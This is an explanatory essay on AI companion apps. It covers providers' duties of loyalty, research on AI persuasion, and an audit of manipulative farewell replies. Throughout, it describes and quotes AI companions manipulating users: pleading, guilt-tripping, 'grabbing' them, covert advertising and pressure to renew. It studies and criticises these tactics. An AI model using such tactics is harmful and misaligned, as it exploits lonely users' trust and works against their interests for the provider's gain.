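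Balkin thought the duties should depend on the service and on how much dependence it encourages, and he didn't want to hold Facebook to the standards of a psychotherapist. By that measure, an AI companion should probably face stricter duties than a social network, because people confide in it.

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, shifted attention from what a company does with data to what its AI does for the user. They called a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and prioritises users' interests. They wanted users or auditors to be able to inspect the system's goals. They also thought an AI could be more loyal than a human professional, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. This may be true of the software, but the company that runs it has financial interests of its own.

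Erickson bases the duty on human-like design. An agent that seems attentive and understanding invites people to treat it as an adviser, so whoever designs it that way takes on an adviser's responsibilities. Ren fits this description well. But this basis could make the duty too easy to escape, because a company could remove Ren's name and warmth and still use everything Mara had confided to sell her things.

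Balkin's version would cover that company because of the information it holds. Lange's would probably cover it too, since he also considers how much an agent invites people to disclose and how long they are meant to use it. He thinks a general assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and told it a good deal about themselves, so OpenAI would have a fiduciary duty to a long-term user who has confided in ChatGPT about his divorce.

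Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a much narrower duty. It applies only when an agent acts on a user's behalf with authority the user has delegated, and they would start with healthcare and finance. A companion that only talks might fall outside it. Ren would fit better if it could renew the subscription itself with Mara's stored card.

### What a loyal Ren could say

Ren's plea clearly breaches a duty of loyalty. It is harder to say whether Ren may advise Mara about the renewal at all, given that the company profits if she renews.

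A lawyer faces the same conflict when a client asks whether he still needs her. Nobody expects her to work for free or to refuse to answer, but she must be prepared to tell him he doesn't. Ren could recommend renewing if it would have recommended the free version to someone who hardly used the paid features. It could tell Mara to go to bed if the company would want this even if tired customers renewed more often.

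According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement, and if she can't do that, she must stop the activity. The company could eliminate much of the conflict on the night of the renewal by keeping Ren out of the decision. Ren could say that it doesn't advise on subscriptions because its maker collects the fee, and the company could send the prices and Mara's usage figures under its own name.

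That would still not address the preceding months, in which training may have made Ren into the kind of companion people renew. Riedl and Desai warn that a company may breach loyalty by giving an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. An auditor who found such an instruction could tell the company to delete it, but a habit the model learned in training is much harder to find and remove.

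Lange advises looking at what the company measures. If it trains Ren on signs that users have benefited, there is no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading but keeps using them because better measures would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start.

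Lange would neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the agent behaves, having outsiders review its training, and keeping records of why the company made each decision. He doubts that this will always be enough. A firm can change how it pays a financial adviser and keep her advice, but when a companion is trained to retain its users, the incentive is more or less built into the advice. Lange concludes that the company has to stop if engineers can't separate the two.

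### Tools, feasibility and paternalism

Erickson argues that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and run the agent, so it can exist even if, as critics may say, Ren is a tool and cannot owe loyalty itself. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. "The agent's loyalty" is therefore shorthand for the provider's loyalty in building and running it. Placing the duty on the provider also covers the case in which Ren learned to plead without anyone intending it, because the duty of care requires the provider to look for such behavior.

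Others may find the duty unworkable. Erickson points out that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint, yet they manage. But this shows only that people can be loyal professionals, and training a model to be loyal may be harder. Aguirre and colleagues admit that a user's best interest is hard to define, especially when her interests conflict with each other or with someone else's. They distinguish this problem from clear disloyalty, such as when a system makes a worse choice for the user because its maker gets a kickback.

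That distinction greatly weakens the objection. A court wouldn't need a theory of the good life to find that Ren had pleaded with Mara for the company's benefit. The duty of care is more demanding, because harm can build up over months without being visible in any one conversation. The company can see the pattern across many users, and Lange thinks it breaches the duty if it could look and doesn't. He acknowledges that looking gives the company even more power over users, since it would learn more about things like Mara's bad nights.

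A duty to act in someone's best interest could also make the agent overbearing. If a user asks for the best vape, a loyal agent might refuse for the sake of her health. Erickson thinks it should be able to mention the risk and still give her the information, as an adviser would.

Lange's duty of good faith gives users more protection here. He imagines a developer who decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resisted them more. The developer expects engagement to fall, announces the change in advance with honest reasons, and goes ahead. Lange still finds a breach, even though the developer is neither greedy nor secretive, because users never authorised anyone to remake their assistant to fit the developer's view of what is good for them.

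Changes that the law requires, or that protect children or third parties, are different. Luka may therefore have been entitled to remove erotic conversation from Replika in 2023, though it still owed users notice. Lange cites research in which the share of posts about mental health in a Replika community rose roughly fivefold after the update.

However, good faith protects people only against changes made after they sign up, so a company could still sell a companion that is bossy from the start.

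### Directors and shareholders

The best-known legal objection is that a company's directors already owe a fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, summarise their 2019 essay *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, which uses Facebook as its main example. They argue that what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders, and they doubt that the company could serve both without giving up targeted advertising, since its only paying customers are advertisers. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that supporters of the information fiduciary idea have been vague about how to reconcile a duty to users with the duty to shareholders.

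Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the duties fall on different parties. The company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors would still owe loyalty to shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where these companies are incorporated, directors are expected to pursue profit within the law, so they couldn't justify breaking the duty to users by citing their duty to shareholders. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already work this way when they act as investment advisers. Tuch adds that a company's temptation to serve itself is often the reason to impose a fiduciary duty.

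Tuch seems to be right that the two duties are legally compatible. But his answer depends on the duty to users being law. If loyalty were only a principle in a company's design guidelines, directors could drop it when it became expensive. Even with a legal duty, companies may have strong incentives to test its limits, particularly when users can't see the breaches.

Two of Khan and Pozen's other objections apply less well to companions. They argue that Facebook, unlike a doctor, offers no expert judgement and doesn't need most of the data it collects to connect people. Ren gives individual advice, and it would be a poor companion if Mara told it nothing. She also pays for it herself. But they also worry that calling a company a fiduciary would distract lawmakers from the business model that causes the harm, and that worry applies to any company.

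### When intimacy is the product

More radical critics think the business model of companion apps is incompatible with a duty of loyalty. Fiduciary law assumes that a professional provides a service, such as surgery or legal advice, and that trust makes the service possible. A companion company sells the trusting relationship itself, so it can't keep its commercial interests out of that relationship.

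Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, give the fullest version of this argument. They adapt Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which someone pursues a thing that promises happiness but actually stands in the way of it. A lonely person turns to a companion for connection, and the company earns more as she grows more attached, whether or not she becomes less lonely. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They describe three ways in which it harms people:

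- Constant affirmation draws users in until they depend on the companion to manage their emotions, and leaving becomes hard.
- Only the user is vulnerable. The company can change the companion's personality or introduce new charges without her consent.
- The companion can take the place of human relationships, and the user loses practice at the more demanding kind.

Muldoon and Parke's examples suggest that some companies make money from attachment. Users have received voice messages from their companions that they had to pay to hear, with a note that sending the first one felt "a bit intimate". Muldoon and Parke also criticise Luka for aiming advertisements at lonely men and at people who had suffered childhood trauma. They cite a study of Replika's app-store reviews that found about 800 reports of companions introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. These reports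 show that the problem exists, but not what share of users it affects.

What a company could do with such a bond goes well beyond renewals. In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025), Erickson introduced the "fake friend dilemma", in which an agent exploits a user's trust to achieve other objectives. Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, lists four kinds of harm that can follow. They are easy to imagine in Ren's case:

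- **Covert advertising:** Ren praises a brand without saying that the brand paid for it.
- **Political propaganda:** Ren keeps mentioning, as a friend might, that one candidate seems more honest than the other.
- **Behavioural nudging:** Ren steers Mara towards habits that suit the company, such as talking to it before she talks to anyone else.
- **Surveillance:** Ren draws out confidences because the company wants the data.

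Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation* describes how a companion could use information about its user's hobbies, her recent stress and her favourite brand's sales to send her a link to new hiking boots when she is most likely to buy them.

A fiduciary duty would forbid nearly everything on these lists. The radical critic answers that the company would still have the same reasons to do these things, in conversations that outsiders rarely see. The duty might even do harm, because a companion legally bound to be loyal would seem more trustworthy and people would tell it more. Muldoon and Parke also object to treating loneliness as a problem for individuals to solve by buying a product. They blame loneliness partly on the decline of public services and community life, which no duty on app companies would restore.

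Psychotherapy suggests that a duty of loyalty can hold even where someone pays for closeness. Therapists charge for an intimate relationship and lose income when a client recovers, yet most people think they should have such a duty. But a therapist has a limited number of clients and a profession that can bar her from practice, whereas a companion company can test thousands of versions of its agent to find the one users find hardest to leave. The comparison therefore suggests that a companion company could be loyal to its users if it gave up this kind of testing. That is close to what Lange demands, and it would be a very different business from one that optimises for retention.

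The radical case's factual claims are also weaker than its moral ones. Muldoon and Parke offer a theory supported by examples, and say these dynamics don't affect every user. The claim that companions displace human relationships has mixed support at best, since the 21-day trial described earlier found no overall effect on those relationships. Muldoon and Parke also exclude general assistants such as ChatGPT because the companies behind them have different incentives, although many people use these assistants for companionship. Their argument is therefore strong against an app that sells closeness in paid stages, but it doesn't show that every commercial companion must be disloyal.

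### Changing who pays and who owns

If the incentive is the problem, one could change how the provider earns money or who the provider is.

Aguirre and colleagues favour changing how providers make money from assistants. They argue that loyalty suffers when revenue depends on how an assistant operates, for example on which products it recommends. That conflict disappears if people pay for the assistant itself, through a subscription or as part of the price of a phone, as with Apple's Siri. But Aguirre and colleagues worry that loyal assistants might then be available mostly to people who can afford them.

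A subscription-only companion would have no advertisers, which would remove the main motive for covert advertising. But most companion services already get most of their revenue from subscriptions, according to Muldoon and Parke, and Ren's plea is for a subscription. A flat price, with no extra fee for romance or voice messages, would at least stop the company from charging more for greater intimacy. Including the companion in the price of a phone might weaken the incentive further, though a user who loved her companion would then find it hard to change phones.

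A **public-benefit company** is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This gives them more freedom to accept lower profits for users' sake. It only partly solves the problem, because the company still needs revenue and its stated purpose may not be its users' welfare. A charity has no shareholders, and Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that public-interest and not-for-profit agents might distinguish themselves by assuring users that their interests come first. But an organisation with a mission can also be disloyal. A charity that used Ren to win Mara over to its cause would be acting much like Lange's other example of a bad trustee, who invests competently but lets her ideological commitments guide her.

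The most thorough change is for **users to run their companions themselves**. If Mara ran an openly available model on her own computer, there would be no renewal for Ren to plead for, and no company could read her confidences or alter Ren overnight. But the model would still have habits from its original training, and many lonely people lack the skill or patience to set one up. Nobody else could notice if she was getting worse over several months, and Lange leaves open whether anyone has fiduciary duties in such a case. Mara might also still grow to prefer Ren to more demanding human friends, even though nobody was making money from it.

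## Does companionship make an agent more persuasive?

All four views assume that Mara's fondness for Ren makes her easier to persuade. That is plausible, since people listen to their friends, but it is an empirical claim, and much of the case against companions weakens if it is false.

Suppose a chatbot Mara had never met could sell her the renewal as easily as Ren could. She might still have good reason to object to the pitch, but her complaint would be about persuasive AI in general, since anyone using a shopping assistant with the same instructions would have the same reason. Critics of simulated friendship could still object to the pretence, but they could no longer say that it gives the company power over her. People whose arguments rely on consent would have less reason to fear that she agrees to things only because she has grown fond of Ren. The duty of loyalty would be least affected,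 because it depends on what a company leads its users to expect, and a company can break it even if the pitch fails.

Researchers have measured fairly well what an agent can get people to do as a stranger, but they have barely measured how much more it can get them to do as their companion, which is what matters here.

### What a stranger can sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive. The catalogue held about 5,500 Kindle titles, and the researchers had marked a random fifth as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models. Readers then said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The researchers also offered to swap the book for a dollar, both before and after telling readers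 about the sponsorship.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score | Change in readers keeping their book, once told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
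| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

(The detection score is the average share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were, with zero for readers who noticed nothing.)

A reader choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page hardly influenced anyone. Replacing it with a chatbot made no significant difference. Readers chose sponsored books much more often when the researchers told the model to persuade them.

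The models rarely lied. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes, and described the others flatly or with caveats. Readers were most likely to end up with a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Ren's selective remark about the yearly plan would work in much the same way.

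The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, and persuaded readers who had seen the labels were about as likely as other persuaded readers to give up their book after the debriefing. But the published margins of error are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. Telling the model to hide its aim had a clearer effect, halving the model's gain over chance, but only 14.6% of readers in that condition noticed any steering.

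The persuaded readers weren't obviously worse off. In each group, between 30% and 39% of readers kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant differences between groups. Most of those who kept the book made the same choice again after learning about the sponsorship.

The readers had no history with the chatbot and used it in a single session, in a study that took about 11 minutes. Salvi and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that repeated contact could either strengthen the effect or make people more sceptical. The result means that much of Ren's power to sell probably doesn't depend on friendship. It also leaves limited room for a bond to increase the effect, at least for free books. A bond could matter more when people are spending their own money and have more reason to be wary of a stranger.

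### A friendly manner

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that a friendly tone did not make a chatbot more persuasive in an experiment with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. An assistant then argued against the experts. It made the same points to everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained the points with analogies from their work or hobbies.

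The neutral assistant without tailored analogies persuaded people most. Adding only warmth or only the analogies made the fall in people's confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain version. The type of assistant hardly affected people's decisions. With each one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

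This result doesn't show that companionship makes an agent less persuasive, because warmth in this study meant only a greeting, praise such as "Great question" and some emojis, all of which a stranger could offer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and tailoring may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, or that the extra words diluted the arguments. People also rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm (4.5 on a seven-point scale), so the cheerful version could add little warmth.

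Their questions about trust are more relevant to a bond. People with more trust in the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, while people with more emotional trust in it moved less, once the analysis controlled for trust in its competence. If affection were persuading people, one would expect roughly the opposite. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, so they can't tell whether the trust or the decision came first.

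Other results are mixed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot changed people's moral judgements although they liked it no more than a control chatbot. But Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This association is weaker evidence than a result from an experiment that assigns flattery at random, but it suggests that praise can work when it is better judged than a stock greeting.

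### How persuasion works on strangers, and how it fades

An AI's ability to persuade strangers seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The models shifted agreement by about 14 points in the first two studies, ordinary people by 4.7 and the debaters by 8.3. Some of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies, after which they shifted agreement by 9.7 points.

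The researchers also limited the AI's messages to a debater's length and speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models were 41% to 52% more persuasive when they talked with people than when people just read a message.

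None of this requires a friendship, but Ren's plea contains no information, so it would have to work in some other way, if it works. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that an AI's effect on what people thought didn't predict its effect on what they did. In one of its experiments, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act. So a bond might add little to an argument about policy and still matter when the agent asks for something.

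Hackenburg and colleagues tested one kind of request, a request to donate to charity. They gave people a £1 bonus and measured how much of it went to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

These effects faded. In a follow-up a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

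Unlike these persuaders, a companion talks to the same person repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated contact on this decay to future research, so for now it can only be inferred. If the persuasive effect faded at a constant rate, it would halve about every three and a half months. If each new conversation then restored its original strength, one conversation a month would keep it above 10 points indefinitely. If the effects instead added up, monthly conversations would eventually shift people by more than 70 points on a 100-point scale, which is hard to believe. Even the lower estimate could be too high, because real decay is probably faster at first and people may tire of an argument they have heard before.

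The decay hardly matters for the renewal, though. The company knows when Mara's subscription runs out and can have Ren bring it up that evening, so the effect only has to last until she renews.

### What familiarity adds

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran the largest test so far of persuasion by a familiar AI. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. At the end, a group of users who had not received these arguments had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36.

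The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually as a brief aside, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. But infrequent mentions don't fully explain the small effect. The estimated effect on people the campaign did reach was still only 0.068, and those whose habits gave the assistant more openings weren't more persuaded.

This is evidence against the idea that a familiar AI can gradually change its users' minds without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about Ren. The open conversation took place with a separate chatbot in the final survey, so the study doesn't compare a familiar persuader with a stranger making the same case. People who trusted the assistant beforehand moved more (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ren also doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade Mara. It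 can message her first, and on the night of the renewal she asks about the subscription herself.

A smaller experiment within the same study gives a better idea of what familiarity adds. In the third week, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant they had been using, and told some of the assistants to present social media favourably. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was smaller than the separate chatbot's on basic income. The comparison is loose because the subjects and instructions differed, but it gives no sign that using an assistant for two weeks or so makes it unusually persuasive.

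Closeness may matter more when people want advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. They felt a little closer to it each day and became a little more willing to take its advice. Neither letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations nor giving it a profile of the user changed how close people felt or led them to accept more impossible suggestions in a test at the end. Willingness to take advice rose with closeness, but also with people's opinion of the chatbot's competence, which could explain the change just as well.

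*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the bond itself. In its four-week trial, people relied slightly more on an AI that behaved as if it wanted a relationship. The measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, so it isn't a measure of persuasion.

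Trust in an AI may not take long to build. Jones and colleagues gave people five conversations with an adviser about tricky reasoning questions. People relied on it heavily from the start, and relied on it less only after learning that its answers were wrong. When people never learned the right answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

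This suggests that a bond could matter in another way. It might add little to people's initial trust in an AI but make them slower to withdraw it when the AI lets them down. Mara might forgive Ren a bad recommendation that would have made her stop using a shopping assistant. This is a guess that none of these experiments tests. Mara would also rarely get the kind of feedback that made people more cautious, since nobody tells her afterwards whether renewing was the right choice.

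### A trial that would settle it

A search found no trial that randomly assigned some people to form a bond with an agent and then measured how well the agent persuaded them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. After a week of friendly texting with an AI and a human, 46% of 22 people complied with the AI's harmless request and 18% with the human's. However, they believed both partners were human, and nobody received the request without the friendship. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four rounds of persuasive conversations with an AI, could help show how trust and persuasion change together. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested emotional farewells in experiments, but after only 15 minutes of chat.

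To test whether companionship makes an agent more persuasive, researchers have to assign people at random to a companion or an ordinary assistant. People who choose a companion differ from those who don't, so comparing Ren's users with people who use a shopping assistant wouldn't answer the question. Kirk and colleagues have already built a tool that could be used for such an experiment. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and could turn it up or down. When they turned it up, the model joked, simulated emotions, confided in the user and showed personal interest. The same model could therefore act as a companion for some people and as a cool, formal assistant for others.

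After four weeks, each person would get a recommendation either from the agent they knew or from an unfamiliar one with a new name and no memory of them. That makes four groups:

| | The agent they know recommends | An unfamiliar agent recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four weeks with a companion | A | B |
| Four weeks with a formal assistant | C | D |

If each letter stands for the share of people who follow the recommendation, then

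effect of the bond = (A − B) − (C − D)

The second bracket is the effect of being used to an AI, and subtracting it leaves the effect of companionship. For example, if A were 75%, C 65%, and B and D both 60%, familiarity would account for 5 points and companionship for another 10. The unfamiliar agent should have the same manner and use the same arguments as the one each person knows. Otherwise the trial would partly measure friendliness again.

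The recommendation could be for a book, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They chose the sponsored titles at random, so the promotion accounted for any selection rate above 20%. A subscription renewal is a worse test, because people who love their companion would renew more often even without a recommendation. But participants should spend money they would otherwise keep, and researchers should measure opinions as well as purchases, since one can change without the other. They should also ask whether people regret the purchase once they know about the sponsorship, and ask again some months later.

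Such a trial would need about 3,200 people in four groups. About 400 people per group are enough to detect a 10-point difference between two groups, but detecting a difference between two differences takes about 800 per group. A trial of this size is feasible, since Velez and colleagues studied almost as many people for twelve weeks.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular use to form, so four weeks should be long enough for some kind of bond. That bond may still be much weaker than Mara's, which she chose for herself and which has had months to develop. A finding of no effect in the trial therefore wouldn't show that long attachments are harmless.

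A second trial could therefore recruit people who already have a companion and randomly assign whether that companion or an unfamiliar one makes the recommendation. It would probably underestimate the effect, because some of what people think of their own companion would carry over to the unfamiliar one, as it did in the study by Hwang and colleagues. It would also need a provider's cooperation, and a provider that learned that its users' affection sells subscriptions would have little reason to publish the result.

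## Do the provider's interests and the user's converge over time?

A provider that knew how well affection sells would still have a reason to use it carefully. A customer who regrets renewing may cancel a month later, and a company that wants to collect fees for years needs to keep such cases rare. On this hopeful argument, Mara wants a companion that is good for her in the long run and the provider wants a customer who stays, so over time the provider will learn to treat her well out of self-interest, without needing a law or duty of loyalty.

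In other trades, the seller's interests and the customer's often converge over time. A barber who talks people into treatments they don't need will probably lose them to one who just cuts hair well. This happens because customers can judge a haircut and go to another barber, and because the barber expects to be in business next year. Companions differ on all three points, and how much they differ depends partly on how the provider earns its money.

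### How companion providers earn

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases, and advertising. In 2025, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp examined six popular apps for their paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and all but the wellness app Flourish sold premium extras.

Advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases give the provider different incentives. Advertisers pay for attention, so each extra minute of chat earns the provider a little more. A subscriber pays the same fee however many messages they send, and each message costs the provider money to compute, so the most profitable subscriber is one who hardly ever opens the app. A provider that relies on subscriptions has no direct reason to keep Mara chatting at midnight, though it may want her to form a habit. It also has a good reason not to mention how little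 she used the app last month. A provider that sells in-app purchases has a reason to time its offers carefully, because people are more likely to buy a voice message from a companion when they are missing it.

Providers rarely publish their accounts, but Character.AI had to when it went bankrupt. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, describes a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. In August 2026 the company earned about $2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising, or roughly 44 cents from each of its approximately 12 million monthly users. It was losing $8–9 million a month. Computing made up about 45% of its costs, which suggests that running the models alone cost more than the business earned.

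According to the declaration, active users averaged about two hours a day on the app. That figure is surprisingly high, and it isn't clear whom it covers. If it is roughly right, a trick that kept everyone for another minute or so each day would raise usage by about 1% and earn well under a cent per user per month in advertising. A patient provider should therefore care much more about whether people come back than about how long it can delay their goodbyes, yet many apps do try to delay them.

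### What the apps do when someone says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could just close the window. In three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it rose above half in the longest conversations. So the most engaged users often tell the provider that they are about to leave, which gives the provider a chance to respond.

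The researchers then had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each app. After four exchanges, the model sent a message like "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.AI | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The apps other than Flourish gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 farewells. About a third of those replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, a fifth implied that the companion would suffer, and 13% used the language of physical restraint. The researchers counted remarks such as "You're leaving already?" as manipulative, but on most definitions a human friend could say this without manipulating anyone, so the total probably overstates how often the apps did something wrong. This objection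 applies less to the replies about physical restraint, since friends rarely restrain each other to stop them leaving.

Flourish belongs to a public-benefit corporation and sold no extras. It shows that a companion can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to tell whether its ownership, its purpose or a well-written prompt made the difference. Chai's low figure is more surprising, because its engineers had earlier trained a version of the app to keep people talking. A commercial interest in engagement evidently doesn't always lead companions to try to stop users from leaving. When they do, the provider may not have written those messages, since users create the characters on Character.AI.

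The audit used simulated users who had new accounts or conversations and left after a few lines, so its results only describe how these apps respond to new users. Someone who had used a companion for months might get more pleading, or less.

### Whether the replies work, and what they cost

The researchers tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five lines based on the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the same five lines, or a neutral reply, from a fictional company's companion and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

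| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Teasing: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Demand: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
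| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, and the teasing one had by far the largest effect. In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity helped to explain the effect of the teasing line, and anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five. The analysis found no role for enjoyment or guilt. It relies on people's own reports of how they felt, so it is weaker evidence than the differences in messages between randomly assigned groups.

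Politeness also kept some people talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about 43% of them the person answered politely, and in three quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough," after it had pleaded several times.

The experiment may exaggerate how well these lines override a person's wishes, because participants said goodbye when the software prompted them, not when they had decided to leave, and most had no particular reason to hurry. The lines might work less well on someone who wants to go to sleep.

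In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teasing line worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. Average enjoyment was about the same with the teasing line as with a neutral goodbye (56.8 against 57.7 in the longer chats), while curiosity was clearly higher (67.7 against 52.5). This fits the evidence that an agent doesn't need a bond to influence people, but a ten-minute difference can't show what effect months of conversation would have.

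The last column of the table partly supports the hopeful argument. People who read the needy line or the one about restraint were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. Some participants in the first experiment had already complained on Reddit that the companion was "clingy". A company that wanted to keep its customers would have reason to drop such lines.

The provider would have no such reason to drop the teasing line, which did it no measurable harm. Readers in the study by De Freitas and colleagues rated that line as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold it against the company the way they did with the needier lines. This differs slightly from the paper's suggestion that such lines escape notice.

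The participants were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, and none of them had an attachment to it. The neutral reply was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the other replies look better. A devoted user might forgive a plea that puts off someone new to the app, or might be more hurt by it.

Ren's reply about the renewal contains both a tease ("I'd been looking forward to telling you about my day") and a needy line ("I'd hate for us to stop"). A provider that learned from these results would keep the tease and cut the needy line. Mara would then get a more pleasant message that was probably better at keeping her awake.

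### What a customer is worth over time

Some simple arithmetic shows how far patience helps. Suppose a customer brings in a monthly margin *m*, which is what she pays minus what it costs to serve her, and a share *p* of customers stays from each month to the next. She pays in the first month, pays in the second with probability *p*, in the third with probability *p*², and so on. Her expected value to the company, known as lifetime value, is

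m + mp + mp² + … = m / (1 − p)

The numbers below are invented:

| The provider's conduct | Margin per month | Retention | Lifetime value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | $10 | 0.90 | $100 |
| Pressure, and a few more people leave | $12 | 0.88 | $100 |
| Pressure, and many more people leave | $12 | 0.85 | $80 |
| Users become dependent | $10 | 0.95 | $200 |
| Users find friends and move on | $10 | 0.80 | $50 |

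Pushing extras on people raises the margin by a fifth in this example, but the provider comes out behind if retention falls below 0.88. At 0.85 it loses a fifth of each customer's value. A small drop in retention has such a large effect because the provider loses every later payment from each customer who leaves. So far this supports the hopeful argument, since a patient provider should avoid conduct that drives people away.

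By the same formula, dependence is valuable to the provider. If users find the companion hard to give up and retention rises to 0.95, each customer is worth twice as much at the old margin. The provider could lower its price until it made only $6 a month per customer, and each would still be worth $120. The companion could be cheap and polite and never plead with users to stay, and the provider could still profit from people who would be better off without it.

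A companion that people keep because it does them good could also reach 0.95, and the company's accounts would look the same in both cases. This is the main weakness of the hopeful argument, because retention measures whether people stay, not why. Retention would be better evidence of satisfaction if leaving were easy.

Providers can't count on producing dependence. In the 21-day trial described earlier, word games were more habit-forming than a companion. But a provider can profit from dependence without aiming for it, and would have little financial reason to help users overcome it.

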